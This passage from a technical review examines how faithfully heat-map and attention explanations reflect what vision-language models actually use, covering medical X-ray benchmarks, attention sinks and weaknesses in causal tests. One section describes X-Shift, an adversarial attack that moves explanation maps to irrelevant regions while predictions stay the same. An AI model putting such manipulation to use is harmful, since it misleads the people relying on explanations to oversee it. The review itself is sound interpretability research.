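The table gives the results for direct answers, in percent. MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. One of the two prompting methods asks the model for the coordinates of its evidence, and the other asks it to name the regions, which a program called MedSAM then outlines.

| Map | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | VinDR-CXR IoU | PadChest-GR IoU |
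|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Prompting with MedSAM | 37.62 | 46.62 | 74.64 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant) | 30.54 | 44.40 | 65.42 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 50.35 | 24.18 | 10.14 | 16.80 |
| Single attention head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
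| Integrated Gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
| Prompting for coordinates | 8.24 | 15.24 | 17.73 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Relevance propagation | 5.67 | 22.61 | 6.84 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 | 33.02 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. Its recall is 99.90% on ImaGenome and 100.00% on the other two collections, so it covers practically every box completely. On ImaGenome, its precision is almost exactly equal to its IoU. Marking the whole image would give nearly the same scores without running a model, because such a map always contains the box, and its precision and IoU both equal the share of the image that the box fills.

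For a single image, the three measures are related by

IoU = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

If the box fills 39% of the image, a map that marks the whole image has an IoU of 0.39. A map with a precision of 60%, about the average for occlusion on ImaGenome, has to cover 53% of the box to match that score. Even a map that lies entirely inside the box scores lower than the whole-image map if it covers less than 39% of the box.

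The ImaGenome boxes are this large because each one marks an anatomical region rather than a finding. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* that a program placed most of these region boxes. A text-analysis program used the radiologist's report to link each finding to a region. The "evidence" for an opacity in one lung can therefore be a box around the whole lung.

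Precision is more informative here when compared with the share of the image inside the box, which is roughly the precision a randomly placed map would get. That share, estimated from the near-whole-image map, averages about 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDR-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. Occlusion's precision is 60%, 22% and 44%, so it clearly finds some of the evidence. Attention rollout gets 13%, 2% and 9%, and relevance propagation is also below the random level on all three datasets. One possible reason is that trained models tend to concentrate attention on a few tokens whatever the image shows.

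### The threshold reverses the order

Computing IoU requires each pixel to be either in or out of a region, so Xiong and colleagues converted every heat map to boxes by the same rule. They kept the highest-scoring tenth of the nonzero pixels, joined neighboring pixels into clumps and discarded clumps of fewer than 16 pixels. They then drew a box around each remaining clump, up to ten boxes.

This rule puts focused maps at a disadvantage on ImaGenome. Pixels making up a tenth of the image can fill at most about a quarter of a box that covers 39% of it, unless the drawn boxes add extra area. Scattered maps may lose many of their pixels because the clumps are too small. But a thin trail of pixels that winds across the X-ray becomes a box as large as the X-ray, which may be how gradient-weighted attention came to mark nearly everything.

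Xiong and colleagues checked the effect of the rule by tuning the threshold for three methods. For each method and model, they chose the value that gave the best IoU on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions. These are the averages over all direct samples.

| Map | Threshold | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed | 20.41 | 44.90 | 41.42 |
| Occlusion | Tuned | 25.84 | 37.57 | 67.12 |
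| Integrated Gradients | Fixed | 13.24 | 37.14 | 21.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | Tuned | 26.40 | 34.54 | 75.53 |
| Single attention head | Fixed | 14.01 | 35.32 | 22.56 |
| Single attention head | Tuned | 25.29 | 30.77 | 70.18 |

Occlusion beats Integrated Gradients by 7 points with the fixed threshold but trails it by half a point with tuned thresholds. The heat maps are the same in both cases, so the conversion to boxes caused much of the original gap.

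Tuning raised every score by making the maps broader, which made recall much higher and precision lower. On the same average, weighted by number of samples, gradient-weighted attention gets about 26.3 without tuning. The three tuned methods therefore do about as well as marking nearly the whole X-ray, and two of them do slightly worse. A tester could avoid the threshold by measuring the share of a map's total that falls inside the box, as Arras and colleagues did with rendered objects.

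### MedFocus

MedFocus is a form of occlusion that covers parts of the body instead of small squares. It uses 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and four left-right pairs. To find them in a new X-ray, it matches the picture to a healthy one whose regions are known, then has MedSAM clean up the outlines. It blacks out the box around each region in turn and uses teacher forcing to measure the damage to the original answer:

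Δ = Σₜ max(0, log P(aₜ | original image) − log P(aₜ | region blacked out))

Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier words of the answer. MedFocus uses the region or pair with the largest Δ as the map. If the answer keeps at least 75% of its probability by this measure for every region, MedFocus marks the whole image, which is a good guess on this benchmark.

Its average IoU on direct answers is 37.93, well above the tuned methods' scores, but two features of the comparison make this lead less impressive.

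MedFocus takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, so on that collection the correct box is usually one of the listed regions or a combination of them, whereas the other methods have to build it from pixels. MedFocus leads the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and 1 on VinDR-CXR. The borrowed list can't explain the whole lead, since MedFocus also does well on PadChest-GR. But accurate regions matter a great deal. When Xiong and colleagues located the regions with Grounding DINO, the average IoU fell to 27.72 with a recall of 99.77%, which is close to marking the whole image, even though the scoring by intervention hadn't changed. The paper doesn't test Grad-CAM restricted to the same regions, which would be a useful comparison.

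MedFocus also identifies evidence the same way the benchmark does, by changing a region of the image and checking whether the answer changes. This resembles the circularity in EAGLE, whose search optimizes nearly the same quantity that its test measures. If this shared method explained MedFocus's result, MedFocus should do best when it uses the benchmark's own editor, but it does worse.

| What MedFocus does to each region | IoU | Precision | Recall |
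|---|---|---|---|
| Blacks out its box | 37.93 | 45.37 | 77.68 |
| Redraws its box with RadEdit | 32.27 | 44.54 | 64.78 |
| Blacks out its exact outline | 33.76 | 43.60 | 69.70 |
| Redraws its exact outline with RadEdit | 32.66 | 45.15 | 65.00 |

So the lead doesn't depend on sharing an editor with the benchmark. But this result doesn't show that black boxes measure a region's effect better than realistic edits do. Nearly all of the gain is in recall. A black box removes healthy tissue as well as the finding, so it may push MedFocus toward larger regions, which get higher IoU scores here.

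Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the location of the blacked-out box mattered. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when they blacked out the chosen region and 0.57 when they blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere. Some of this large gap results from the selection method, because MedFocus chose the region for having the largest effect.

Some of the rival methods were also run with weaker settings than usual. RISE used only 64 random masks per image, when it normally uses thousands. Occlusion covered squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and removing so little may have hardly any effect when a finding fills half a lung.

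### What a flipped answer proves

When the answer flips, the tester learns that something in the box was necessary under this particular edit, but the edit may have removed more than the finding. Pérez-García and colleagues describe this problem for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a chest drain. Because the two usually appear together, an editor that removes the pneumothorax may also remove the drain. When they used RadEdit to erase only the pneumothorax, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% on ordinary X-rays to 17.9% on the edited ones, because it had been relying on the drain. If the editor had also erased the drain, the classifier would probably have switched to "no", and a tester would have wrongly concluded that it could recognize a pneumothorax.

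RadEdit can protect a drain if the user marks it as an area to keep. Otherwise, RadEdit may also change pixels outside the box. Pérez-García and colleagues discard edits that score poorly on an automatic check, and they say that unwanted changes are possible with any generative editor. Xiong and colleagues don't describe protecting areas or checking the quality of the edits.

A flipped answer also doesn't show that the model used the whole box. The model may have used only a small patch of a lung, and a faithful map of that patch would have low recall and a low IoU. Precision is easier to defend because it doesn't penalize a map for leaving out parts of the box. The next table compares precision for the two strongest methods. The last two columns come from a separate test of 303 samples on Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

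| Collection | Occlusion, six models | MedFocus, six models | Occlusion, Lingshu-7B | MedFocus, Lingshu-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 60.25 | 64.65 | 70.17 | 70.49 |
| VinDR-CXR | 22.13 | 16.00 | 35.52 | 29.75 |
| PadChest-GR | 44.03 | 41.05 | 61.38 | 50.06 |

By precision, plain occlusion is about as good as MedFocus or better everywhere except on ImaGenome with the original six models. Precision has its own bias, since small maps stay inside the box more easily and occlusion's maps are smaller. Still, MedFocus's large lead in IoU depends on assuming that the model used everything in the box.

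The edits outside the box don't prove that the model used nothing else. A question still passes if they lower the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60, because the answer doesn't change. Xiong and colleagues say that the box has to matter, but other parts of the image may matter too. The outside edits still make the filter stricter than erasing the finding alone. *MCD* (2026), which uses similar checks to choose training examples, warns that a test based only on removal can favor edits that simply wreck the image.

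### Edited pairs of everyday photographs

MedGround-Bench tests region maps on X-rays, but there seems to be no equivalent published test for everyday photographs. Several studies have already built the image pairs such a test would need, and one measured how often editing alone changes an answer.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests explanations in words. The researchers used an editor to remove one object from each photograph. When the removal shifted the model's answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned that object. They rejected a pair if more than 20% of the pixels changed or if less than half of the change fell on the object, and about 5,300 pairs passed. As a control, they had the editor redraw 500 photographs without removing anything and tested Qwen3.5-9B on both versions.

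| Edit | Answers that changed, answer given first | Answers that changed, reasoning given first |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn, nothing removed | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Object removed | 9.4% | 13.8% |

Removing an object clearly changes more answers than redrawing alone. But redrawing still changed more than a third as many answers as removal when the answer came before the reasoning, and more than half as many when the reasoning came first.

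MedGround-Bench has no such control inside the box, and it needs one for some models. Gemma3-4B answered about 1,190 ImaGenome questions correctly in direct mode, and 42 of them (3.5%) passed all the checks. Redrawing alone changed answers at about the same rate in the photograph study. The 42 cases may well be sound, because the two studies used different editing tools, images and models, and the edits outside the box should catch many unstable answers. A tester could find out by having RadEdit redraw the box with the finding still in it and keeping only the questions whose answer stays yes.

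Human checks and size limits also help. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, erased objects one at a time from 307 everyday scenes to make 1,306 edited versions, and had people confirm that each object was gone. They left out objects that covered more than 30% of the image, because an editor tends to add new things when it fills so large a hole. The average ImaGenome box in MedGround-Bench exceeds that limit.

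Wen and colleagues also measured the size of an effect rather than whether an answer changed from yes to no. They collected five descriptions of each version of a scene from each of 19 models and calculated how much the meaning changed when an object was removed. This ranks the objects in a scene by their effect on a particular model, and testers could compare a region map with that ranking. The study itself compared the models with people, and they agreed on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes. Two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%.

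Counting questions would also suit such a test. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Alshanqiti and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary images with versions edited to change the number of things to count, and records where the evidence is. Each version has its own correct answer, as when a planted letter changes from K to T. When an edit removes an object, the surroundings may still suggest it. For this reason, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) erases single objects from photographs and filters out cases where the model still detects them.

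The closest existing test of maps on photographs is in *AnswerMap*, which deletes the region each map selects and counts how often the answer changes. With Qwen3-VL-8B and questions about text in photographs, deleting the region chosen by the paper's own method changed 51.1% of the answers, compared with 50.3% for occlusion's region and 9.4% for a random region of the same size. Occlusion does very well here, although it resembles the test more closely than most methods do.

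It is uncertain how far the X-ray results apply to such photographs. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu et al.) reports that models often fail to base their answers on the right part of a medical image, and that earlier work found them able to do so with natural scenes. MedGround-Bench filters out many of those failures before scoring any map. But a method that misses a faint lung finding spread over half the image may still locate a small, sharp word on a street sign.

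## Why maps that look right fail causal tests

A map can cover the racket neatly and still fail when a tester removes the racket. The cause may be how information moves through the model, how a program turns scores into colors, or the test itself.

### Attention sinks

Language models tend to put much of their attention on a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that begins the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found sinks among visual tokens too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a few visual tokens, mostly in the background, received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup".

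They identify a sink from the vector x that represents the token inside the language model. In a few fixed positions, a sink's vector has enormous values, and the marker that begins the text has them in the same positions (numbers 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). The measure is

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √(mean of the squares of all entries of x)

where d runs over those positions. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20, so one value has to be 20 times the typical size of an entry. Kang and colleagues then blocked the text from attending to the sinks. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens clearly lowered it. The brightest spots on the attention map had mattered less than spots chosen at random.

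*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer models on questions about small objects with known bounding boxes. It counted a token outside the box as a sink if the token received at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. To remove a sink, its method changes the vector that makes other tokens attend to the sink and leaves the rest of the sink's content alone. The table shows five of the models.

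| Model | Image attention on sinks | Top token in the box, before | Top token in the box, after | Same answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% | 0% | 85% |

In the first four models, removing the sinks made the map look far better while the answers stayed nearly the same. The object gained no attention, but it ranked highest once the sinks no longer outranked it. The sinks' attention went back to the text. The cleaned map is still useful for locating objects. When Qwen3-VL-8B zoomed in on the most-attended area partway through its reasoning, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. But this doesn't show that the model's original answer came from that area.

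Sinks seem to depend little on the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the tokens that become sinks in the language model are nearly identical across images, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer processes them. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) distinguishes these from sinks that form in the vision encoder and carry over into the language model. *SAGE* (2026) reports that early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the prompt does change where middle layers attend.

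Asking two questions about the same photograph exposes a sink, because the bright spot stays in the same place for both. Removing the spot and checking whether the answer changes also exposes it. A randomization test would probably miss it, because the language model's learned weights produce the sinks and randomizing those weights should change the map.

### Information that has moved

The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so some information about the racket can end up in the tokens next to it. A map still shows each token's score at the token's original position, even when the token holds information from other patches.

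Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, measured how far the information spreads. They used photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 could identify an object, but not after noise covered it. This excluded objects the model guesses from context. They then ran the encoder on the unaltered photographs and replaced some of the resulting visual tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. The last three columns show how many correct identifications became wrong.

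| Tokens replaced | Average number | In a description | In a yes-or-no question | In an open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| With one ring of neighbors | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| With two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Top tokens by Integrated Gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is highly localized, and a few dozen of the 576 tokens do hold most of it. But after they replaced the object's own tokens, the model still answered yes 85% of the time, even though they used only images on which it had failed without the object's pixels. The neighboring tokens must have contained enough information to answer. Some of this may be spillover, if the object's edges fell into patches that the researchers hadn't counted.

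The figures for random tokens are hard to reconcile with the clear drop Kang and colleagues found when they masked random tokens. They may have masked many more tokens, and they used different questions. Their finding that sinks matter little doesn't depend on this comparison, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues confirmed it with a different method.

The model may not need information about where in the image its visual tokens came from to name objects. When *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* shuffled all the visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B still named 62% of the objects, compared with 58% before. Its score for drawing boxes around them fell from 35% to 2%.

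To catch this kind of error, the tester has to change the pixels before the encoder runs. Suppose a map marks a token just beside the racket, and that token has picked up information about the racket. Removing the token may change the answer, so the map can pass a token test. Blurring the pixels at that spot doesn't change the answer, because they show only the court.

### Attention weight and contribution

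An attention weight is only one factor in what a token adds, because in a single attention step the token contributes its weight times its value vector, the content it passes on. A patch of sky with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.06. A racket with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 makes one of length 0.10. An attention map would show the sky 12 times as bright as the racket, even though the racket contributes more.

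In the four models whose answers held up after the removal, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output. Their share of the output still doesn't measure their effect on the answer, because later layers may not use a contribution or may cancel it with another.

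Tokens that receive little attention can matter more than an attention map would lead a reader to expect. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) took the quarter of the tokens with the least attention in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder and replaced their value vectors with the image's average. The share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 45.0% to 30.8%, while the score for naming real objects stayed at about 74. The share fell only to 39.6% when they replaced a random quarter, and to 42.4% when they replaced the quarter with the most attention. The low-attention tokens had therefore helped to produce the invented objects, and someone using the encoder's attention map to trace a mistake would have looked in the wrong places.

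More attention on the right object does not reliably help, either. Zhang, Martin and colleagues moved the attention freed from the sinks onto the image, which raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged. Kang and colleagues got modest gains from a similar change, but only when they limited it to selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute attention separately). When they redistributed attention in every head, the model could no longer answer at all.

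Information from the image can also reach the answer indirectly, through the words of the question. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked the 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 to describe 80 photographs and blocked the words of the answer from attending to the image. The model still wrote sensible descriptions, and the objects in them matched those in the original descriptions with an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 means identical lists. When they instead blocked the question from attending to the image, the score fell to 0, although this may be partly because the model was too disrupted to write anything useful. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of videos with two candidate descriptions, found that visual information enters mainly while the model processes the candidates, before it starts to answer.

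A map of attention from the answer to the image leaves out both the value vectors and the indirect routes by which the image influences the answer. Attention rollout includes the indirect routes but not the value vectors, and Yuan and colleagues argue that most methods still follow too few routes and so underestimate the image's influence. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* recommends weighting attention by its gradient, but on LLaVA-1.5 such maps ranked the important regions last. Removing pixels affects every route at once, so removal tests expose these errors, while comparing the map with a human-drawn box does not.

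### Evidence found but not used

An attention map can highlight the right part of the image even when the model's answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares, layer by layer, how much attention LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models give to the evidence for a question and to the rest of the image. It uses VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around that evidence. In the deeper layers (about 16 to 26 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), the evidence received much more attention per token than the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was correct. The paper concludes that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

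The measurements support a weaker claim, because attention to a box doesn't show that the model extracted useful information from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that highlighting the attended area in the picture made the models more accurate, but this shows that the area contained the answer, not that the model had extracted it before the highlighting. They located the area using the 10% of layers whose attention best matched human-drawn boxes on about 100 examples. This is a sensible way to build a highlighter, but it selects layers because their attention looks right to people.

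*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more directly whether the information was there, using pairs of images that differ in one countable detail, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited copy with three. Across 197 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same number after the edit.

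For every layer, the researchers trained a small network (a probe) to read the count from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar number for an edited image, a probe with more than 90% accuracy on held-out examples assigned the true count a probability above one half at some middle layer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. In these cases, the model answered "two" even though the true count was available in its internal state.

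Zhou and colleagues also looked for the point at which the evidence starts to affect the answer. At one layer at a time, they took the internal state from the edited image and put it into the run on the normal image, again at the last token only. They measured the shift in

margin = score of the true count − score of the familiar count

where "true" means the count in the edited image, and the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

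| State swapped after | Average shift in margin | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 26 | 0.067 | 22% |
| Layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| The final layer | 0.301 | 100% |

Nearly all of the jump came from the attention step in layer 27. Swaps in layers 4 to 10 had almost no effect. The full shift, a margin of 0.301, multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about 1.35, so an extra leg barely changed the model's preference between the two counts.

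Swapping the last token's state shows that, in the middle layers, this state doesn't yet determine the answer, even when a probe can read the count from it. The swap can't show that the earlier layers' computation was irrelevant, because at layer 20 the evidence may still be in the visual tokens or the words of the question, and it may not reach the last token until layer 27.

A middle-layer attention map could highlight the third leg perfectly in such a case. Erasing the leg would show that the map is unfaithful, since the model says "two" either way. Measuring overlap with the leg would miss the problem, and so would a planted-evidence test that leaves wrong answers in the sample. Randomizing the late layers would not help either, because a middle-layer map doesn't depend on them.

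### Maps that find the object in the question

Some methods try to identify what each visual token represents. Neo and colleagues ran the tokens' internal vectors through LLaVA-1.5's output layer, which normally turns the model's state into the next word. In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the tokens on the object produced its name at the layer that worked best for each photograph. The figure for the smallest Qwen2-VL model was 6.5%.

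The Token Activation Map (TAM) starts from similar scores, so it tends to highlight whatever object the word names. This may be why TAM, like LLaVA-CAM, looks convincing but had a synergy score close to that of a random map. A token can produce a word even if the model didn't use that token in its answer. Neo and colleagues found background tokens that produced numbers, apparently the count of apples in the picture, but removing those tokens didn't change the model's description.

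An answer to a question about position can depend very little on the tokens of the object it names. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs of two household objects and asked where one was relative to the other. They also asked for each object's bounding box. Like Neo and colleagues, they replaced tokens after the encoder had run.

| Tokens replaced | First object located | Relation correct | Relation correct, same number of random tokens |
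|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% | – |
| First object's own | 19.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| With one ring of neighbors | 2.6% | 89.7% | 94.5% |

Without the object's own tokens, the model could rarely draw a box around the object, but it answered the question about position almost as well as before. A map that marked the object would look right but fail this test. Liu, Li and colleagues infer that the model uses the rough layout of the scene instead of exact positions. The lower accuracy in the last row suggests that the surrounding tokens supply part of that layout. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 got 24.8% on a question with four choices, about what guessing would give, so its results add no evidence here.

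Box-overlap scores don't detect this behavior, and neither does MedGround-Bench, which keeps only answers that depend on the named finding. Testing with a second object that fits the same description reveals it, as does removing the object when the answer might have come from elsewhere.

### Cleaner pictures from the same scores

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches, so a map made from its visual tokens has 576 numbers for 112,896 pixels. InternVL3.5 merges patches, so each of its tokens covers 28 by 28 pixels. The smooth outlines in published maps come from interpolating between these numbers. An outline that follows the racket's frame more closely than the patches do can't have come from the token scores alone.

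Smoothing also changes the ranking. Here are invented scores for a row of seven patches, before and after averaging each one with its neighbors (counting the space beyond the ends as zero).

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Averaged score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The top patch falls to a tie for fifth, and patch 3, which had no score, rises to second, even though the second row uses no new information about the model.

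Liu, Chen and colleagues clean their maps by replacing the score of any patch that scores more than ten times as high as each of its neighbors with the neighbors' average, then blurring the whole map. They reason that real evidence forms clusters while noise appears as isolated patches. That is often true, so the cleaning will remove many sinks, but it will also remove real evidence that fills a single patch, such as a distant racket. The assumption comes from what photographs usually look like, so the cleaned map partly reflects the researchers' knowledge of photographs.

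Applying a threshold to a map hides near-ties between regions. If the racket scores 0.51 and the court 0.49, a cutoff of 0.50 leaves only the racket visible, and the viewer can't tell that the court scored almost as high.

The position of the patches matters as well. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* points out that a token that has absorbed information from a wider area still gets a single cell on the map, and that a different grid can spread the same evidence differently. A tester can check for this by shifting the photograph a few pixels, because details on the map that jump to new places came from the grid.

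Box-overlap scores tend to reward smoothing because objects are solid shapes, and deletion tests can reward it too. To measure how much this processing contributes to a score, the tester can run the same test on the unprocessed map and on a random map processed the same way.

### Maps changed on purpose

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a 2026 workshop paper by Babadi and Karimipour at the machine learning conference ICML, presents X-Shift, an attack that alters an image so that the map moves toward an irrelevant region while the prediction stays the same. They report that people can't see the alteration. The attack worked on three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with texts but doesn't write answers, and no predicted probability changed by more than 0.004.

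The maps moved only partway. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the overlap (IoU) between the top patches before and after was 0.45 to 0.55. If both sets have the same size, the share of top patches that stayed is

2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

or roughly 62% to 71%. On another collection, Flickr30k, overlaps of 0.73 to 0.87 mean that 84% to 93% stayed. That is enough to mislead someone in individual cases, but the average map still had most of its original top patches. Whether the same thing works on assistants that write answers is a separate question, which the paper doesn't test.

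Benchmarks can't reveal such tampering, because their images are unaltered and a method's average score doesn't show whether its map is right for a particular image. A randomization test wouldn't reveal it either, since a map can depend fully on the learned weights and still be open to manipulation. The suspect image itself has to be tested. If removing the highlighted region leaves the prediction unchanged, and removing some other region changes it, the map is wrong for that image, whether or not tampering is the cause.

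### A faithful map that looks wrong

Suppose a photograph shows a bowl of apples on a market stall, with a small sign that has the word "apples" on it. An assistant correctly says that the bowl contains apples, and the map highlights the sign. An annotator would draw a box around the fruit, so the map would get an IoU of 0. But if the answer changes to "pears" when we change only the word on the sign to "pears", and stays "apples" when we replace only the fruit with real pears, the assistant was relying on the sign and the map is correct.

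Backgrounds can work the same way, as when a model asked about a racket answers yes because the image shows a court, or a classifier detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain. Maps are most useful in these cases because they reveal a shortcut that the correct answer hides. A developer who picks the method with the best-looking maps may choose one that hides these shortcuts.

The same kind of bright spot can be misleading in one model and informative in another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a bright background token is usually a sink that passes on almost nothing. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that such tokens in Gemma-4 supply most of the attention output in their layers, and that suppressing them changed the 12-billion-parameter model's answer 15% of the time. Most of Gemma-4's layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the sink at the start of the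 text, and image tokens take its place. A map that marks these image tokens is right about which tokens the model uses, even if they carry little information about the picture at that spot.

How often influential tokens lie away from the object is hard to say. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, added noise to an image and then restored one token at a time inside the vision encoder. The effect of a token is

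Γ = (s_restored − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy)

where s is the score for how well the image matches a text. Over 100 examples with CLIP, Γ had a correlation of only 0.062 with the overlap between the token's patch and the object's box. In five larger models with repeated runs, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.09.

This falls short of proving their claim that a token can matter without being on the object. Their main example is a token with a large effect (Γ = 0.718) and an IoU of 0.049 with the object's box. But a patch is much smaller than a box, and one that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an IoU of 0.05, so this token may well be on the object. Other influential tokens had no overlap with the box, which is better evidence. Even so, by the middle of the encoder a token outside the box may contain information from inside it, so its position doesn't show that the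 model used the background. Editing the pixels would test whether it did.

### When the test is at fault

The experiment by Neo and colleagues also shows how a correct map can fail a causal test. Removing exactly the object's own tokens changed few of the yes-or-no answers, so a tester would probably reject a map that marked those tokens, even though the model needed the object's pixels. The test gives the wrong result because it removes the tokens after the object's information has spread beyond them.

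Models that process the picture twice can cause a similar mistake. InternVL3.5 receives a small version of the whole image along with enlarged tiles. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the model named 83.3% of the objects. Removing an object's tokens from the tiles lowered this by 6.6 points, removing them from the small version lowered it by 9.5, and removing them from both lowered it by 50.1. Either version is often enough, because the joint loss is about three times the sum of the separate losses, though the paper describes the two as working in synergy. A tester who deletes tokens from only one version would wrongly conclude that the object hardly matters.

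How the image is corrupted can even reverse a result. For the small model SmolVLM, Kumar S and colleagues report that restoring the most influential token recovered 17% of the lost score when they corrupted the image with diffusion noise. When they blurred the image instead, the figure was −49%, meaning that restoring the token lowered the score further. They ran this model only once and rightly draw no firm conclusion, but the measurement depended on more than the token.

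The best way to tell a bad map from a bad test is to also test a region already known to matter, for example because editing it changes the answer. The tester scores this region the same way as the map and compares both with random regions of the same size. In the experiment by Neo and colleagues, disrupting the object's tokens and one ring of neighbors changed 51% of the yes answers, while disrupting a slightly larger number of random tokens changed none, so a test with regions that wide can detect evidence. In Liu, Li and colleagues' questions about position, disrupting the object's own tokens did hardly more damage than disrupting random ones. A map can't be expected to do better there, so failing that test is little evidence against it.

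If the confirmed region fails too, the tester can widen it, change pixels before the encoder runs, try another replacement, or remove two regions together in case the model can use either one. If the confirmed region passes each time and the map's region does no better than a random one, the map is wrong.
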